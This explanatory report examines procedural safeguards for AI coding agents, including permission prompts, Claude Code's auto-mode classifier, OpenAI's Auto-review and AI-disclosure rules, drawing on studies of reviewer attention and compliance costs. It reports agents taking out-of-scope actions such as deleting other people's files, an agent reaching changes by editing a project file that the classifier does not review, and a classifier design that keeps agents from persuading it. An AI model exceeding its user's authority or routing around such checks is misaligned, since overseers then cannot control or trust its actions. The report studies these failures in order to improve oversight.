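# When Procedural Safeguards for AI Agents Are Adopted or Rejected

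## What it means to adopt a safeguard, and what complying costs

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions with tools, such as running commands or editing files, with limited human direction. For example, an agent can add code to a program and run it, instead of suggesting code for a person to paste in and run, as a chatbot does. Definitions differ on borderline cases. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 30 widely used products and counted a system as an agent only if it could work with little oversight, pursue a high-level goal through several steps of its own choosing, change things outside the conversation, and handle loosely specified tasks of different kinds.

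People who work with AI agents have introduced procedural safeguards to keep humans responsible for an agent's work. These are required steps, such as an approval, a statement or a check. Users readily follow some of them and ignore others, and sometimes they follow one exactly and nothing improves. To tell these cases apart, we need to be clear about what "adopting" a safeguard means and what the step requires of the person who carries it out.

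### Where safeguards act on a coding agent

Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, is a convenient example. Suppose a programmer types "fix the failing tests". According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the agent might then run the tests, read the errors, search for the relevant files, read and edit them, and run the tests again, using each result to choose the next step. It can run any command that the programmer could run from the same terminal. Anthropic says that once the fix works, the agent can also record the change in the project's version history and open a pull request.

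A pull request is a proposed change to a software project, submitted for review. On the code-hosting site GitHub, it proposes merging code from one branch (a parallel line of work) into another, and GitHub's *About pull requests* presents it as a place to discuss the change before it becomes part of the project. A maintainer decides whether to accept it. According to Open Source Guides' *Understanding governance for your growing project*, maintainers are the only people who can commit code in some projects, while in others they may write no code. They usually feel responsible for the project's direction, and they will have to deal with the agent's code after the contributor has moved on.

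A project can first intervene before any of this starts, by banning AI-written contributions or requiring advance permission for them. It can put the rule in an instruction file that Claude Code loads at the start of each session.

Approval comes next, while the agent works. In Claude Code's "Manual" mode, the programmer gets a permission prompt to allow or refuse each file edit or shell command. "Accept edits" mode drops the prompts for edits and common file operations, and "Plan" mode produces a proposal without changing the source files. Recent versions usually start in "Auto" mode, where a second automated system, called a classifier, reviews most actions in the background and blocks the risky ones without asking the programmer.

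Disclosure and sign-off apply when the change is ready. Claude Code follows built-in instructions to add attribution lines to commits and pull requests, which disclose that an AI took part. Sign-off goes further because a named person states that they take responsibility for the contribution, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

The people who receive an agent's work have to verify it. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* describes two such steps for the company's own Copilot agent. If a project requires approvals before merging, the approval of the person who requested the work does not count, so someone else has to review it. By default, the project's automated workflows, which can access passwords and other secrets, do not run until a person has inspected the change and clicked a button.

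An audit, if anyone conducts one, comes last and requires a record. Claude Code writes each message, tool use and result to a file on the programmer's computer, and GitHub keeps session logs for Copilot's agent.

Many of these safeguards can be turned off, often by the person whose work is being checked. The programmer chooses the permission mode, can remove the attribution lines with one setting, and holds the log. A project can configure Copilot's workflows to run without anyone clicking to approve them. GitHub's rule that the requester's approval doesn't count is harder to get around, but it matters only in projects that require approvals.

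### Four things people call adoption

Suppose a software project "adopts" a disclosure rule, which obliges people to state whether, or how, they used AI. That could mean four different things:

1. The maintainers write the rule into the project's guide for contributors.
2. Contributors sign up to it, perhaps by ticking a box when they open a pull request.
3. Contributors carry it out, change after change, including when they are in a hurry.
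4. The statements alter an outcome: a reviewer looks harder at generated code and catches a fault, or a fault surfaces later and a named person answers for it.

Adopting a safeguard on paper means writing the rule and signing up to it, while adopting it in practice means carrying it out. The rule is meant to change outcomes, but none of these steps guarantees that it will.

Outsiders mostly see documents about safeguards, because carrying out a rule leaves a record only if someone keeps one. Often even the documents are missing. Staufer and colleagues looked for public information on the safety of the 30 agents they studied and found none for 135 of 240 entries. They recorded "none found" separately from confirmed absence, so some of those entries may involve good practices that were never made public. They also relied on documents and demonstrations and did not test the agents, so a filled-in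 entry is mainly evidence of what a developer has published.

### Decoupling

Sociologists studied the gap between written rules and daily work long before AI agents existed. In *Institutionalized Organizations*, Meyer and Rowan (1977) wanted to explain why organisations build elaborate formal structures that fail to govern what their members do. They argued that many procedures spread because society expects a proper organisation to have them, rather than because they coordinate work well, as the prevailing theories held. A firm with a safety department and up-to-date accounting looks responsible, gets credit more easily and can defend itself against charges of negligence, whether or not the department makes anything safer.

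A general rule can conflict with particular work, as when a mandated curriculum does not suit the pupils in a class. The organisation could resist the rule and lose support, or apply it rigidly and let the work suffer. It could also admit that the rule does not fit, which undermines the rule, or promise reform, which undermines the present arrangement. Meyer and Rowan thought that organisations commonly respond instead with decoupling, a gap between the rules they formally adopt and what they do. Staff work things out informally, managers avoid looking too closely, and inspection becomes ceremonial. In one of their examples, hospitals treat patients but try to ignore information on cure rates. Insiders and outsiders keep the arrangement going by assuming good faith and overlooking signs to the contrary.

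The theory also suggests that decoupling is easier where outsiders cannot judge the product. Meyer and Rowan observed that customers and governments can inspect a car, but a lawsuit cannot so easily discredit a high school graduate. Agent-written code can be checked only in part. A maintainer can run the tests and learn fairly easily whether a change works, but has almost no way to check whether the contributor understood the change or read a command before allowing it. Many procedural safeguards concern that kind of conduct. The theory may apply less well to small projects, because Meyer and Rowan reasoned mainly from schools, hospitals and large firms that depend on public confidence. The three maintainers of a volunteer project may feel much less pressure to keep up appearances.

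A gap between policy and practice does not prove bad faith either. In *Faking it or muddling through?*, Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012) studied 17 multinational corporations through 359 interviews and found that firms under identical pressure let practice diverge from policy in different ways and for different reasons. Where local units responded without coordination from the centre, some gaps were deliberate and others were unintended.

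Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, added a distinction that is important for AI safeguards. The familiar gap is between policy and practice, where people do not follow the rule. In means–ends decoupling, people follow the rule but doing so does little for the goal. From a review of earlier research, Bromley and Powell argued that this second gap had become more common and more consequential. They expected that when organisations monitor activities whose link to the goal is obscure, internal structures grow more complex, reform never finishes, and resources drift away from the core purpose.

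A programmer who allows eighty commands in an afternoon without reading any of them has fully complied with a rule requiring approval. An inspector who checked only for compliance would find nothing wrong. Enforcement can get people to follow a rule they have been ignoring, but if the required step does not work, stricter enforcement only makes people perform it more often.

### What complying costs, and who pays

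When people accept a rule but don't carry it out, the reason is often compliance burden, meaning the time, effort, learning and discomfort involved in following it. The most useful account of this burden comes from research on public services. *Administrative Burden* (Moynihan, Herd and Harvey, 2014) divides the burden on citizens dealing with the state into learning costs, compliance costs and psychological costs. Learning costs come from finding out that a programme exists and whether one qualifies. Compliance costs, which are narrower than compliance burden, come from forms and documents. Psychological costs include stigma, stress and a sense of lost control over one's affairs.

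All of these also apply to a contributor who faces a disclosure rule. They must find out whether accepting an autocomplete suggestion counts as using AI. They must write the statement and perhaps work out which tool produced which lines. Then they must submit it to a reviewer who may think less of them for it.

Burdens like these can have large effects, even when they look trivial to whoever designs the form. Moynihan and colleagues cite surveys in which 43% of the people eligible for the Earned Income Tax Credit, an American benefit for low earners, did not know that it existed. Reminders from the tax authority raised take-up by 41% among people who had not at first claimed. Of the people who probably qualified for food stamps but did not get them, 27% said that they would not apply, and many gave reasons to do with dependence or being seen. These people all stood to gain money, while a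 disclosure rule usually offers nothing to the person who follows it, so burdens probably deter people at least as much there.

Moynihan and colleagues do not treat burdens as bad in themselves, since many serve a legitimate purpose. They argue that the division of work between the state and the individual is often a deliberate political choice. Burdens also fall unevenly, and Herd, Hoynes and colleagues (2023), in *Administrative Burden as a Mechanism of Inequality in Policy Implementation*, describe them as both a source and a consequence of inequality. In a software project, a newcomer who does not know the local customs probably needs more effort to learn a rule than a regular contributor does.

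Reviewers do the extra checking that AI-authored code calls for. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) asked 239 practitioners in 31 countries matched questions about human-authored and AI-authored pull requests. For the AI-authored ones, 64.9% had less initial trust and 61.1% wanted more evidence before approving. If doubts remained, 43.9% would block an AI-authored change, compared with 19.4% for a human-authored one. Similarly, 29.3% named unclear ownership as a reason to pause on AI-authored changes, compared with 14.6% for human-authored ones. These are self-reports, and observed reviews might differ. A disclosure or sign-off rule moves part of the checking back to the contributor, while the reviewer and the project's users get most of the benefit.

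The computer scientist Cormac Herley described the same mismatch in online security in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* (2009). He argued that users who ignore advice on passwords and suspicious links are behaving rationally, because following the advice takes everyone effort every day, while few people suffer an attack and banks refund most of the stolen money. In his illustration, an attack hits 1% of users a year and takes each victim ten hours to clear up. That averages six minutes per user a year, or about 0.98 seconds a day. Any daily precaution that takes longer uses more of the users' time than the attack does.

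Herley's calculation counts harm to users. An agent that deletes a company's database can harm thousands of people who never used it, and a society might reasonably want users to spend much more than a second a day on preventing that. But harm to other people, however large, does not by itself give the programmer using the agent a self-interested reason to take that care.

Burdens also add up. Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008), in *The Compliance Budget*, interviewed 17 employees of two large commercial organisations and found that their decisions to follow security policies depended on the burdens and benefits they experienced or anticipated. Herley also wrote that users have an effort budget, and once they have used it up, they can take on a new precaution only by dropping an old one. A safeguard that takes little effort on its own may therefore fail because users already have several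 others to follow.

### A decision rule

These ideas fit into one inequality. A person complies when

c + s < b + pF

Here c is the effort of complying, including learning what the rule requires, and s is the harm complying does to the person's reputation, such as a reviewer's lower opinion. On the other side, b is the private benefit of complying, p is the chance that someone notices a breach, and F is what the person loses if that happens.

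The figures below are invented and describe a contributor deciding whether to disclose that an agent wrote their code. The units could be dollars or minutes. In every row, b = 0 and F = 10,000.

| Situation (invented figures) | c + s | b + pF | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point: c = 5, s = 100, p = 0.001 | 105 | 10 | Ignores the rule |
| The project halves the form: c = 2.5 | 102.5 | 10 | Ignores the rule |
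| The project checks more: p = 0.02 | 105 | 200 | Complies |
| Disclosure carries no stigma: s = 0, p = 0.001 | 5 | 10 | Complies |

Halving the form does not bring about compliance, because the form was not what prevented it. More checking does once p, the chance of detection, exceeds 0.0105, or about one in a hundred. A harsher penalty can also work in the arithmetic, but at the original p even a tenfold increase in F raises the right-hand side only to 100, just short of what is needed. A volunteer project also has few penalties available beyond rejecting the change and banning the account.

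If s is zero, the original one-in-a-thousand chance of detection is enough, so the size of s matters. The evidence suggests that it depends on who is judging. *The Transparency Dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) found that disclosing AI use lowered trust in the person who disclosed it, across tasks from communications to artistry. In a study at a large Chinese technology company, Gai and colleagues found that reviewers rated AI-assisted engineers 9% less competent, and that the penalty came from reviewers who had not adopted AI tools themselves.

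Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026), in *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review*, tested whether the penalty persists where nearly everyone uses AI. They had 447 Microsoft engineers, 97.8% of whom generated code with AI, review the same four pieces of code under randomly assigned labels. The AI label had no detectable effect on ratings of the author's competence, and the margin of error excluded a penalty as large as the one Gai and colleagues had found. Labeling the author as junior did lower the ratings. The experiment covered a single company and did not check whether each participant had noticed the AI label, so it does not show that s is zero everywhere, but it does suggest that s shrinks as AI use becomes ordinary. Disclosure would then be easier to obtain, and perhaps less informative, since nearly every contribution would carry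 the same statement.

Reputation also affects the other side of the inequality. University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less*, the researchers' summary of the trust experiments, reports that being exposed after staying silent seems to erode trust even more than disclosure does. This larger penalty favors disclosure only if exposure is likely enough, because the discloser loses s for certain, while the concealer loses F only with probability p. If exposure hurts twice as much as disclosure, and effort and benefit are negligible, disclosure is the better choice only when the chance of exposure is above one half.

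The inequality describes someone who weighs the decision, and people often do not. Moynihan and colleagues point out that many more people take part in savings plans when participation is the default. Claude Code's attribution lines are also a default, so a programmer who never opens the settings discloses AI use without deciding to. A contributor who has never read the project's guide cannot respond to p or F, and a reminder would probably do more than a penalty.

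Norms can make people more or less willing to comply. A contributor may disclose because respected colleagues do, even if no one would detect a failure to disclose. But contributors may also resist a rule that is easy to follow if it feels like an accusation. According to psychological research that Moynihan and colleagues draw on, people care about whether a procedure treats them fairly at least as much as they care about its result.

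Inattention is harder to fit in, because some safeguards exist to make a person pay attention. Pressing a key to allow a command takes almost no effort, and reading the command first takes more. If nobody can later tell a considered approval from a reflexive one, the chance of anyone noticing the inattention is close to zero, and the inequality predicts that people will press the key without reading the command.

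## Asking a person to approve each action

A permission prompt can be a strong safeguard because a refusal stops the agent's action completely, but it depends on the user reading the request. By August 2026, Anthropic had stopped using prompts as the default on most of its plans because it had enough evidence that users often didn't read them.

### The prompt and the ways around it

To act, a language model outputs a request, such as a shell command that deletes a folder, and the program around the model carries it out. In Claude Code's manual mode, that program allows harmless operations like reading a file. For most others, it checks whether the user has already written a rule that covers the request. If no rule applies, the program shows the user the request and carries it out only if the user agrees.

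The user usually sees one line of code. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compared the approval prompts of existing products and found that prompts to approve a command, the most common kind, give the least information. A short command can also run much more code than it shows. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code the file contains.

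Users have three main ways to stop the prompts. They can click "don't ask again", write an allow-rule that approves a type of command in advance, or switch to a bypass mode that turns off the checks. Some allow-rules amount to a bypass. For example, a rule that approves every command beginning with "python" approves anything a Python program can do, including deleting files and sending data elsewhere.

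According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 49.5% of active command-line users had manually created an allow-rule for shell commands by June 2026. 5% allow any shell command and another 43% have rules like "python", but Anthropic doesn't make clear whether these are percentages of all users or only of those with rules. A quarter of interactive sessions start in bypass mode, and 62% of users have used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command.

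OpenAI found the same habit among its own staff. Its coding agent, Codex, works inside a sandbox that limits its access to files and the network, and it needs approval only to go outside the sandbox. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that a sizable minority of internal users had allowed all commands starting with "python".

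Users may bypass approval prompts because the interruptions slow them down. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), one practitioner said that prompts defeat the purpose of a faster tool, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt had not made the command's effect clear. Because the study examined only reports of damage, these counts don't show how often bypassing prompts causes it.

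### What a 97% approval rate can tell us

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users who still get permission prompts approve 97% of them, up from the 93% reported in its earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The company takes this as a sign that many people approve reflexively, though it also says that most of the prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

That second point weakens the first considerably. If one request in a hundred is dangerous, a perfectly careful user will approve the other 99. OpenAI's automated reviewer for Codex, which doesn't get tired, approves 99.1% of the requests it receives.

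Hospitals have the same problem of interpretation. Prescribing software warns doctors about drug interactions and unsuitable doses, and doctors dismiss many of the warnings. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a review of 23 studies, found that clinicians overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of alerts, and that experts judged between 29.4% and 100% of the overrides they checked appropriate. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* describes one of the larger American datasets, in which clinicians accepted 40% of 24,849 drug-interaction alerts. The researchers examined 496 overrides by the 62 providers who overrode alerts most often and judged 68.2% of those overrides appropriate.

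Anthropic also reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the whole plans presented for their approval, but only 3% of individual permission requests. Users are therefore willing to say no. The gap is probably due partly to attention, but the content of the requests also differs. People can reject a plan because they prefer another approach, while a command that lists the contents of a folder gives them little to object to. These figures can't separate the two explanations, which would require testing whether users refuse a planted command that they ought to refuse.

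### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic tested whether people would approve a dangerous command, using 1,053 paid professional testers hired through a research vendor. The testers worked on a coding task in an environment built for the study, and knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of a single permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm. Anthropic also tested the same commands on the classifier that reviews actions in place of the user in auto mode.

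The testers caught 143 of the dangerous commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers had approved, while the testers caught only 6 that auto mode had allowed. The two therefore overlapped on 137 commands and both missed 110.

| Who checks, per 1,000 dangerous commands | Stopped | Let through |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Testers, early in a session | about 170 | about 830 |
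| Testers, after 50 or more prompts | about 50 | about 950 |
| Testers, all sessions | 136 | 864 |
| Auto mode | 890 | 110 |
| Auto mode and a tester, either of whom can block | 896 | 104 |

The last row assumes that testers would behave the same way if a classifier were also checking commands. On that assumption, the person adds little, because testers caught only 5% of the commands that auto mode missed, compared with about 15% of the ones it blocked.

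It is unclear how far this result applies to ordinary programmers. Anthropic makes the product, paid for the study and published the results in its announcement of the new default. The testers were working on other people's code, so they had less reason to protect it than someone with a real database to lose. On the other hand, they knew they were being evaluated and the commands were clearly dangerous, both of which should have made the task easier. Anthropic does not report how many safe commands the testers and auto mode would each have refused.

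The decline over a session is less certain than the overall result. Each tester faced one dangerous command, so the fall from about 17% to about 5% comes from comparing different people. Testers who got through more than 50 prompts may have clicked quickly from the start, and Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomised when the dangerous command appeared.

People did far better in an independent experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). In it, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. Participants who had to approve or block each action individually blocked 59.6% of those seven.

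Several differences could explain the gap. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, and there were only 18. More than a third of the actions were overreach, so refusing was a normal response, while Anthropic's testers had one bad command hidden among routine ones. This suggests that much of the failure comes from how prompts are written and how rarely one calls for a refusal, and that better prompts could prevent some of it. Even under Yan's easier conditions, though, people approved about 40% of the overreach.

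Yan also tested whether people would do better by setting rules in advance. A third group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, including spending money and deleting things. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so they were still prompted for most decisions. This group blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than the people who approved each action. A person had approved 133 of the 148 overreach actions that went through. The comparison is slightly weaker than a fully randomised one because Yan later recruited extra participants for this group alone.

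### Habituation to browser warnings and clinical alerts

People pay less attention to a warning the more often they see it. This habituation is the usual explanation for figures like Anthropic's, but research on browsers shows that it isn't inevitable. *Alice in Warningland*, by Akhawe and Felt, examined more than 25 million security warnings in everyday use, using data collected by Firefox and Chrome. People continued past a tenth of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings and a quarter of Chrome's. They continued past a third of Firefox's warnings about insecure connections and, as WeLiveSecurity (2013) reported, 70.2% of Chrome's.

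The researchers offered two explanations for the Chrome figure. Users might be ignoring valid warnings, or Chrome might be showing so many invalid warnings that users were getting worn out. The second explanation seems to fit coding agents better. Anthropic estimates that developers have to answer dozens or hundreds of security prompts a day, nearly all of them about harmless commands.

*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) uses health records to test two possible explanations for why clinicians stop responding to alerts. One is overload, where clinicians have too much work and too many uninformative alerts to sort through. The other is desensitisation, where clinicians respond less to an alert after seeing it repeatedly. For coding agents, fewer approval prompts would relieve overload, while desensitisation might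 also call for prompts that look different when the danger is greater.

People who receive more alerts do tend to override a larger share of them. *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* covered three years of warnings about drugs that can harm the kidneys. Prescribers who received 20 or fewer warnings overrode 70% of them on average, compared with 90.5% for the 40 prescribers who received more. Reviewers judged only 29.4% of 289 sampled overrides appropriate, so in this case a high override rate did reflect poor decisions. But the two groups may already have differed in their patients or habits, so the data are consistent with habituation but don't prove it, as with Anthropic's testers.

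### Replacing the person with a classifier

Claude Code's auto mode sends fewer decisions to the user by sorting actions into three tiers. Operations that can't change anything, such as reading and searching files, run immediately, as do actions that match the user's narrower allow-rules. Edits to files inside the project also run without review, because the user can inspect and reverse them through version control. Everything else, including shell commands and web requests, goes to a classifier. Auto mode suspends broad allow-rules, such as one that permits any "python" command, because they would let the riskiest commands skip the classifier.

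The classifier is a language model, and Anthropic explains that it works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second reasons through the case before deciding. The classifier should block actions such as destroying data, sending it to outsiders, weakening security and interfering with other people's work. It should also treat anything the agent chose on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. For example, a request to "clean up my branches" does not authorise deleting a batch of them.

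The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent couldn't use them to persuade the classifier to approve an action, and removed the output because it can contain instructions planted by an attacker. As a result, the classifier may lack the information needed to identify what a command refers to. For example, if the agent cancels job "abc123", the classifier's input may not show who owns that job.

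Anthropic tested an early version of the classifier on 10,000 real actions by its employees, and it wrongly blocked 0.4% of them. On 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped, the classifier missed 17%. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented.

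When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. It then relies on human review, which worked poorly in the experiment, just when the agent has repeatedly tried something suspicious. People may look harder at rare prompts, but in one of Yan's groups, where a model had already screened out the routine actions, participants still approved 46.1% of the overreach it passed to them.

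OpenAI's Auto-review does a similar job for actions that would cross the boundary of Codex's sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate it with 10,000 actions, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 would previously have required a person's approval. Auto-review approved 713 of the 720 and denied seven. Codex found a safer alternative for four of the denied actions and stopped to ask the user about the other three. Auto-review caught 90.3% of synthetic cases in which an agent overstepped. Trębacz and colleagues warn that testers misled it and that it never reviews what happens inside the sandbox.

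Auto mode started as an option that users had to turn on. Anthropic first wrote that it was "arguably a regression" for someone who approves every action carefully, and that its main audience was people who would otherwise skip the checks. By August 2026 Anthropic was comparing auto mode with the average user clicking through prompts, and on 14 August it became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the individual Pro and Max plans and the Team plan. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), later versions start in auto mode on every plan. In October Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default in most of its other Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans.

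These two judgements of auto mode are compatible because the first compares it with a careful reviewer and the second with a typical one. Anthropic still recommends that users review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production systems (the live systems that customers depend on).

### What outside tests found

Independent researchers have found much higher miss rates on harder cases. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 deliberately ambiguous maintenance tasks, such as cancelling old jobs or deleting stale files, where some of the likely targets belonged to other people. Auto mode let through 81% of the actions that went beyond the user's authority, partly because the agent sometimes made the change by editing a project file, which skips the classifier. Among the actions the classifier did review, it missed 70.3% of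 those that exceeded the user's authority and wrongly blocked 31.9% of the safe ones. Ji and colleagues stress that their result isn't comparable with Anthropic's 17%, because they designed their tasks to test the limits of what the user had authorised.

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, reused those tasks in November to find out why the checkers fail. They tested newer versions of Claude Code and Codex, along with Qwen Code, another coding agent. Claude Code's checker approved 54% of out-of-scope actions, Codex's 93% and Qwen Code's 80%. Using a stronger model as the checker didn't reliably help. Claude Code's misses fell from ten of 24 to one, but only because the stronger model refused to give a verdict at the second stage, which the product treats as a block.

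The main problem was that requests left out limits on what the agent could change. Of 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in what the user had written nor in anything the agent had read. For example, a user might ask for old files to be deleted without saying that only their own should go. Yang and colleagues then added one sentence to each request stating whose files or jobs the agent could change, in which environment and for which component. They showed the checkers the same actions again, with and without that sentence.

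| Checker | Out-of-scope actions approved: original request → with scope stated | Authorised actions blocked: original request → with scope stated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code | 67% → 8% | 42% → 2% |
| Codex | 92% → 20–26% | 10% → 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% → 20% | 29% → 2% |

Stating the scope also changed what the agents tried to do. When they repeated all 128 tasks with the extra sentence, none of the three proposed an out-of-scope action. This is probably a best case, because the researchers wrote the sentences from the answer key and real users would leave things out. Stating a rule also doesn't guarantee that actions that break it will be blocked. In one run, Codex's checker rated 30 actions low for authorisation and medium for risk but approved 16 of them, usually with a comment that the effect was small or reversible.

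Neither team showed the same commands to people, so we don't know whether a person would have done better. But the user who made the request has one clear advantage, because they know what they meant.

Anthropic also commissioned outside testing. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, attacked the classifier with synthetic cases, and Anthropic's fixes cut the miss rate from 12% to 7%. Trajectory Labs tested prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads, and none of its 720 attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode. Even in bypass mode, only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against the latest Claude models, so nearly all of the protection in that test came from the models themselves rather than from auto mode.

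In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the developer Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is better than constant approval requests but wants more independent confirmation. He points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through, and he prefers to keep agents away from any data or tools that could cause harm.

Anthropic has some evidence from real use. It had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. But users chose their own mode, and some choose manual approval because the work is dangerous. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an Anthropic article about its customers, describes a cloud engineer at the software company Gusto who switches out of auto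 mode whenever he works on production infrastructure. If many users do that, manual sessions would contain more serious harm even if manual review worked just as well as auto mode.

### How experienced users supervise

Experienced Claude Code users review fewer actions individually before they run, and they interrupt the agent more often. According to a summary on jc-aiwiki of Anthropic's February 2026 usage study, new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while people with at least 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Over a similar range of experience, interruptions rose from 5% to about 9% of the agent's turns. Experienced users seem to let the agent work and step in when it goes wrong.

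Surveys give a similar picture. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 69.2% of practitioners interrupt, redirect or stop an agent while it works, and 52.3% check the result afterwards. Asked about approval prompts, 47.7% said they read them carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. Respondents also said they save their attention for what looks risky, and 76.6% look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges.

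In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents and found that those who review code carefully don't necessarily review actions carefully before approving them. Among developers who carefully review most or all of the generated code, 61% often approve at least one type of action without close review, similar to the 67% among the others. Developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents were more likely to do this than those who hadn't (70% against 43%), and the difference persisted after adjusting for how long and how often they had used agents.

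Developers who inspect diffs, the line-by-line record of what changed, were less likely to approve destructive commands or access to secrets without scrutiny. These are correlations in self-reported data, but like the plan figures, they suggest that people review better when they have something concrete to judge.

That makes plan approval an attractive alternative. The user reviews the plan once, before the agent has done anything, and it describes the intended result in ordinary language. The review is also a natural time for the user to state the scope that Yang and colleagues found missing from requests. But a plan can't cover every command, and the agent may improvise when it runs into a failed login or a missing tool, so something else still has to check the individual actions.

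### Who answers when no one said yes

When a person approves each action, it is easy to assign responsibility after an accident. But the experiments suggest that people often approve reflexively, with little judgement, as the inequality in the previous section predicted. It seems unfair to blame a programmer for approving "python3 setup.py" when the prompt gave no hint of what the file would do.

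Under auto mode, the user may have approved only the mode itself, and since August 2026 many users haven't had to choose it. The Gusto engineer in Vorwerck's article takes the traditional view that "you're still responsible for what happens," so he checks each step by hand when a mistake would be catastrophic. An engineer at Nuro, a self-driving company, uses auto mode for all his coding but personally reviews comments on colleagues' code before they go out. Anthropic's advice about high-stakes work assumes that every user can tell which actions to check personally, and someone who lets an agent run overnight has to decide this before knowing what the agent will try.

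Without the prompt, the user also loses a chance to notice a misunderstanding. The person who asked for old files to be deleted might have recognised a colleague's name in the command, which the classifier can't do unless someone has specified whose files are off limits. Mistakes may also become more uniform, because a flaw in one widely used classifier affects everyone who relies on it, while human reviewers miss different things.

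Assigning responsibility then depends on reconstructing what the user asked for, what the agent did, and why the checker allowed it. Only 20% of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey log or audit their agents' actions. In one run where the request stated the scope, Codex's checker approved 17 out-of-scope actions. Yang and colleagues had set out to record every decision, but they lacked the full reasoning behind 10 of these approvals, so they couldn't determine why the checker had ignored a rule written in the request.

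## Asking people to disclose that they used AI

A disclosure rule leaves people free to use AI as long as they say so. The American Association for Cancer Research (AACR) has a fairly typical rule for research abstracts. Its *Abstract Submission Guidelines* (2025) require authors who used AI to produce new text to disclose this in a sentence at the end of the abstract. Authors who used AI in the study itself must describe its use in the methods section. Either way, every author is responsible for checking the finished abstract.

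Editors and readers can use a disclosure statement to decide where to look harder. This works only if authors know about the rule, recognise that it covers what they did, and are willing to admit it. If they don't disclose their AI use, other people usually can't detect it. Most of the evidence comes from scientific publishing, where journals began writing such rules in 2023, and mainly concerns authors who used chatbots to write or edit text. Fewer measurements come from software projects.

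### The study of 5,114 journals

He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, classified the AI policies of 5,114 leading journals as of January 2025. Of these, 3,556 (about 70%) required disclosure, 27 banned AI use, two allowed it without requiring disclosure, and 1,529 had no identifiable policy. By October 2025, almost 800 more journals required disclosure.

He and Bu then estimated how much AI-generated text appeared in the abstracts of 5.2 million papers published between January 2021 and June 2025. The amount rose sharply from 2023 in journals both with and without a policy. Average monthly growth on a logarithmic scale was 0.042 in journals with a policy and 0.059 in those without, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.722).

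Their main detection method estimates the share of AI text in a large group of papers and can't identify individual ones. It assumes that the group's vocabulary is a mixture:

observed word frequencies = (1 − α) × human frequencies + α × AI frequencies

Here α is the share of AI text. Suppose "pivotal" makes up 1 in every 1,000 adjectives in human abstracts and 11 in AI-written ones (these numbers are invented). If it makes up 3 in every 1,000 in this month's abstracts, the best estimate of α is 20%, because 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 11 = 3. He and Bu did this for all adjectives at once, choosing the α that made the observed counts most likely. Two other word-counting methods gave almost the same trend, and ZeroGPT, an online detector, gave a roughly similar one.

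The method can mistake formulaic technical prose or the English of non-native speakers for AI text. It also can't distinguish a paragraph that AI wrote from one that AI polished, and many journals don't require authors to disclose polishing. He and Bu didn't know when each journal had introduced its policy, so some policies may have been too recent to affect the papers they studied.

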